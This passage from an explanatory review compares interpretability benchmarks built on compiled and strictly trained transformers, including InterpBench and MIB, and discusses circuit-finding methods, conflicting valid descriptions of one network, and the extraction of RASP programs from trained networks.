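Their main tool is the interchange intervention. Take a model M, a base input b, a source input s and an internal variable V. Then

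IntInv(M, b, s, V)

is the output of M on b when V has the value it would have on s. In program A, let b be 10110 and s be 00100, and let V be the average. On b the average is 0.6. Replacing it with 0.2, the value from s, changes the output from 1 to 0.

Interchange intervention training, an earlier method, assigns each variable V of the program to a part Π(V) of the network. It then penalises any difference between

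IntInv(program, b, s, V) and IntInv(network, b, s, Π(V)).

This isn't enough, because parts without an assigned variable may still affect the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 in one part, but two other parts also each compute x, and the output is

(3x + 2) + x − x.

The output is always right. Swapping the value of the first part also has exactly the effect the program predicts, because the other two parts still cancel. But swapping the value of only one of those two changes the output, so the model does use them.

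Gupta and colleagues' strict version adds a second penalty for any difference between the correct output for b and IntInv(network, b, s, U), where U is a part that should be unused. A third penalty is for errors the network makes without any intervention. They trained the main 16 networks until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on the validation data.

The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 networks, 85 of which follow Tracr programs, including 59 programs from TracrBench. The other network does indirect object identification (IOI), a popular test task in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". It follows a simplified version of a mechanism that researchers had proposed for GPT-2. One attention head finds the repeated name, another passes that information on, and a third raises the probability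 of every name except the repeated one.

GPT-2 is a poor reference for this task. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the values of single parts of GPT-2 small, parts inside the proposed mechanism changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, and parts outside it 0.9%. Some outside parts had larger effects than some inside ones. The averages exclude one MLP because the proposal didn't cover it, though it changed the output 99.9% of the time. In the InterpBench network for the same task, the median effect was 99% for parts inside the mechanism and 0 for the rest.

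### Are the unused parts really unused?

The guarantee is weaker for other interventions. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the unused parts at once with their average values, the 14 of the 16 main networks that choose among categories still gave the right output 63% to 100% of the time, depending on the network. The other two, which output numbers, were right 52.5% and 0% of the time. The network with 0% computes the fraction of x's, as in the example above, and its outputs counted as wrong if they were off by 0.05 or more. With a tolerance of 0.25, 84% were right, but that is lenient for a fraction between 0 and 1.

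Gupta and colleagues suggest that replacing so many values at once pushes the network into unnatural states. The training may also be responsible, since it swapped only one unused part at a time and so never penalised the effects of swapping several together. For the 69 networks added later, each training step swapped a random half of the unused parts together.

Setting a single unused part to zero sometimes had a large effect too. In one network, zeroing the median unused part changed 75% of the outputs. The strict penalty allows an unused part to add a constant, and setting the part to zero removes that constant. An explainer that tests parts by zeroing them could therefore lose points for correctly reporting an effect.

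### Which methods find the circuit?

A circuit is the set of parts and connections that a network uses for a task. Gupta and colleagues used the main 16 networks to test five methods for finding circuits.

- ACDC works backwards from the output, replaces the value that each connection carries, and drops the connection if this makes little difference.
- Subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep by gradient descent, with a penalty for keeping too many. One version selects whole parts and another selects connections.
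- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once.
- EAP with integrated gradients repeats the estimate at several points between two inputs and averages the results.

The score is an AUROC over connections, which is the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it. The paper plots these scores without listing them, but it gives statistical comparisons. The table shows the chance that ACDC scores higher on a randomly chosen network than the other method does on another randomly chosen network, where 0.5 means no difference.

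| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, parts | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |

In an earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, ACDC and subnetwork probing performed about equally well. Testing on known circuits revealed a difference between ACDC and the version of subnetwork probing that selects parts. The paper also calls ACDC significantly better than the version that selects connections, but the difference is tiny, and p = 0.03 is weak evidence when the paper makes ten such comparisons.

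EAP's poor result may be due to the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because training continued until the networks made no errors. EAP depends on gradients, so it would do worse on these networks than on ordinary ones.

### The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, reused the idea. They trained one network with a known IOI circuit and tested circuit-finding methods on it and on ordinary language models. Since an ordinary model has no known circuit, they measured how well a proposed circuit C reproduces the behaviour of the full model N:

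f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the strength of the preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and ∅ is the model with every part disabled. The final score, CMD, is the area between f and 1 as the circuit grows from nothing to the whole model, so 0 is best. The labels "average" and "contrast" in the table show whether a disabled connection carries its average value or its value on a contrasting input.

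| Method | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 on IOI (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, average | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, contrast | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Measuring each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |

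The methods rank quite differently in the two columns. Exact measurement, which EAP only approximates, was the best method on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they used fewer examples because the method is slow, and it tests connections one at a time although they may work together. But its AUROC on the known circuit was 0.28, and reversing the ranking would raise that to 0.72, so the ranking contained information but in the wrong order. The scores may have been signed or sorted incorrectly.

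The random ranking scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, which also suggests that small differences on this single network mean little. Plain EAP came close to the best method here, so its last place on InterpBench doesn't seem to generalise. The comparison between columns is still a useful warning, because information flow routes, which compares vectors without intervening on the model, matched a version of EAP on the known circuit but did far worse at reproducing GPT-2's behaviour.

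Known circuits have since had a smaller role. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a public competition based on MIB, with eight new circuit-finding methods from three teams. The results table repeats the older methods' known-circuit scores but leaves that column blank for the new methods, which have scores for reproducing a model's behaviour but not for finding the right connections.

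MIB also uses interchange interventions on real models to test hypotheses about how they compute answers. One hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If researchers find where the model stores the carry and insert the value from 30 + 47 while it computes 17 + 25, the answer should fall from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the best method produced the predicted answer 65% of the time at its best layer. The other 35% are hard to interpret because the model may not carry the one this way, or the method may have missed where it does. In a compiled network, the steps are known in advance, so such failures can only come from the method.

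### Do results on compiled networks carry over?

Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks a "minimum bar rather than a full validation". An explainer could exploit these networks' tidy arrangement of variables, which trained networks lack. Thurnherr and Scheurer agree that compiled networks are unsuitable for developing explainers but consider them valid for testing, since a method that works on trained transformers should also work on these simpler ones. Gupta and colleagues similarly describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, in which failure rules a method out for large models.

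This argument assumes that compiled networks are easier in every respect. Lindner and colleagues note that a method might rely on something that only real models have, and the small gradients in InterpBench may be an example of this problem. Failure on compiled networks is therefore evidence against a method, but the method might still work on real models.

Making the weights more natural can also undo the guarantee that the program describes the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues used training to compress the residual streams of compiled networks. The network that computes fractions of x's needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions. A network that sorts numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the originals was only about 0.8, so the program no longer described it exactly. It had apparently begun to store each number's target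 position as a single quantity, where the compiled network had one dimension for each possible position.

Strict training produces more natural weights than Tracr does. For the x-counting program, the divergence between a network's weight distribution and that of an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for Tracr and 0.16 for InterpBench, which uses strict training. But the divergence was even lower, at 0.12, for networks trained without the strict penalty, whose "unused" parts do affect the output. Natural-looking weights are therefore no evidence that a network follows the intended program.

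The small size of these networks is a harder problem. Each InterpBench network runs one short algorithm, while a language model does many things at once. A RASP program also maps a sequence to definite outputs, whereas parts of a language model often just make some next words more or less likely. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders because the InterpBench networks have too few features to test them meaningfully.

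Trained transformers may also solve the same tasks differently from compiled ones. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns in their programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks. The similarity varied, and the patterns for reversing a sequence matched only partly.

### Several valid descriptions of one network

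Even for a fully known network, the reference answer may not be the only correct one. Program B stores the fraction of zeros, which is 1 minus the fraction of ones, so "MLP 1 marks the ones, writing 0 for a one and 1 for a zero" is also accurate, though awkward. Interchange interventions can't distinguish the two descriptions, because any value swapped in from another string fits both.

That difference is only in the labels. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) leave out such relabellings and still find large numbers of conflicting descriptions. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler steps compute XOR, such as "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x".

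The network was small enough to search through all its circuits. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. The network was also searched for places where each of two candidate algorithms could be located. There were 159 locations at which every interchange intervention had the predicted effect, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five. It fell as the networks had to learn more logical functions at once, up to about four. If this holds more generally, networks with a single task, like those in InterpBench, may be especially prone to having many interpretations.

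The 85 circuits are weaker evidence than they seem because Méloux and colleagues counted a circuit as perfect if it gave the right outputs with everything else removed. They didn't require the removed parts to have no effect in the full network, as strict training does, and that requirement would presumably exclude many of the 85. The 159 locations are a more serious challenge to InterpBench because they pass the same kind of test its networks must pass. Gupta and colleagues checked that each network fits its own program but didn't check whether it also fits others, so an explainer might lose points for a different but equally valid description.

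Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. If an explanation only has to predict how a network responds to changes, several can be good enough. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make the same predictions from different basic quantities.

### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask only whether two networks work in the same way, so they don't have to choose one description.

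Their method makes variants of a network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether the network's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear transformation can turn one into the other. The score, called congruity, is 1 if the variant is closer about half the time, which means the two networks are indistinguishable, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

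Sun and Toneva tested this on a larger version of the two-program illustration. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs for it, four that sort the list and check the result and two that detect duplicates by counting. Using the technique from InterpBench, they made 100 networks for each program, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score distinguished mechanisms that accuracy could not, and it was higher for more closely related programs.

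It wouldn't separate every pair of programs. A linear transformation turns the fraction of ones into the fraction of zeros, so programs A and B would probably count as the same. This seems reasonable if they differ only in labels, but an explainer that has to describe what a stored value means still needs to identify the right fraction.

Sun and Toneva also applied the score to language models doing the IOI task. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The evidence is weaker here because the families also differ in training data and architecture, and the method used the earlier circuits to decide which parts it could change. Two of the Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models.

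### Programs extracted from trained transformers

The strongest reply to the objection about transfer starts from trained weights and derives a program from them. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style transformers in the ordinary way on algorithmic tasks and formal languages, then rewrote each network as a program in a version of RASP. The program is exact if the network's normalisation steps can be replaced by linear ones, but it can be enormous. To simplify it, they removed every operation that made little difference to the output and replaced learned matrices with simple ones where possible. They counted a program as a success if it matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

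For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network was converted into a 56-line program and a four-layer network into a 16,201,616-line program. Both were simplified to equivalent three-line programs. The short program counts every character at once and turns the counts directly into a score for each possible answer. For a binary string, this would be neither program A nor program B, because it counts both symbols.

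The method worked mainly on networks that generalise to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150.

| Tasks | Extraction succeeded |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic, network generalises to longer inputs | 8 of 8 |
| Algorithmic, network does not generalise | 0 of 3 |
| Formal language, network generalises | 9 of 14 |
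| Formal language, network does not generalise | 0 of 3 |

This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce the kind of program that RASP describes, at least in small networks. But the learned programs can differ from the ones people write. For each number in a list, Tracr's sorting program counts the smaller numbers and uses that count as the number's position in the sorted list. The program extracted from the trained network repeatedly finds the smallest number larger than the current one. This difference may come partly from the task format, since the trained network writes the sorted list one number at a time.

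Extracting programs still leaves the problem of multiple descriptions. Huang and colleagues found two programs for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats. One encodes groups of three symbols in a feed-forward step, and the other uses only attention operations. Different random starting points for training and different pruning settings can also yield different programs, although the results were often similar. The pruning finds one program that reproduces the network's answers, but others may reproduce them too.

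The method hasn't been shown to work on language models either. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model probably can't be written as a simple RASP program, but may contain short programs for particular tasks. The program they extracted for copying a string without repeated symbols uses a pattern called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies the symbol that followed it. Other researchers have found induction heads in real language models.
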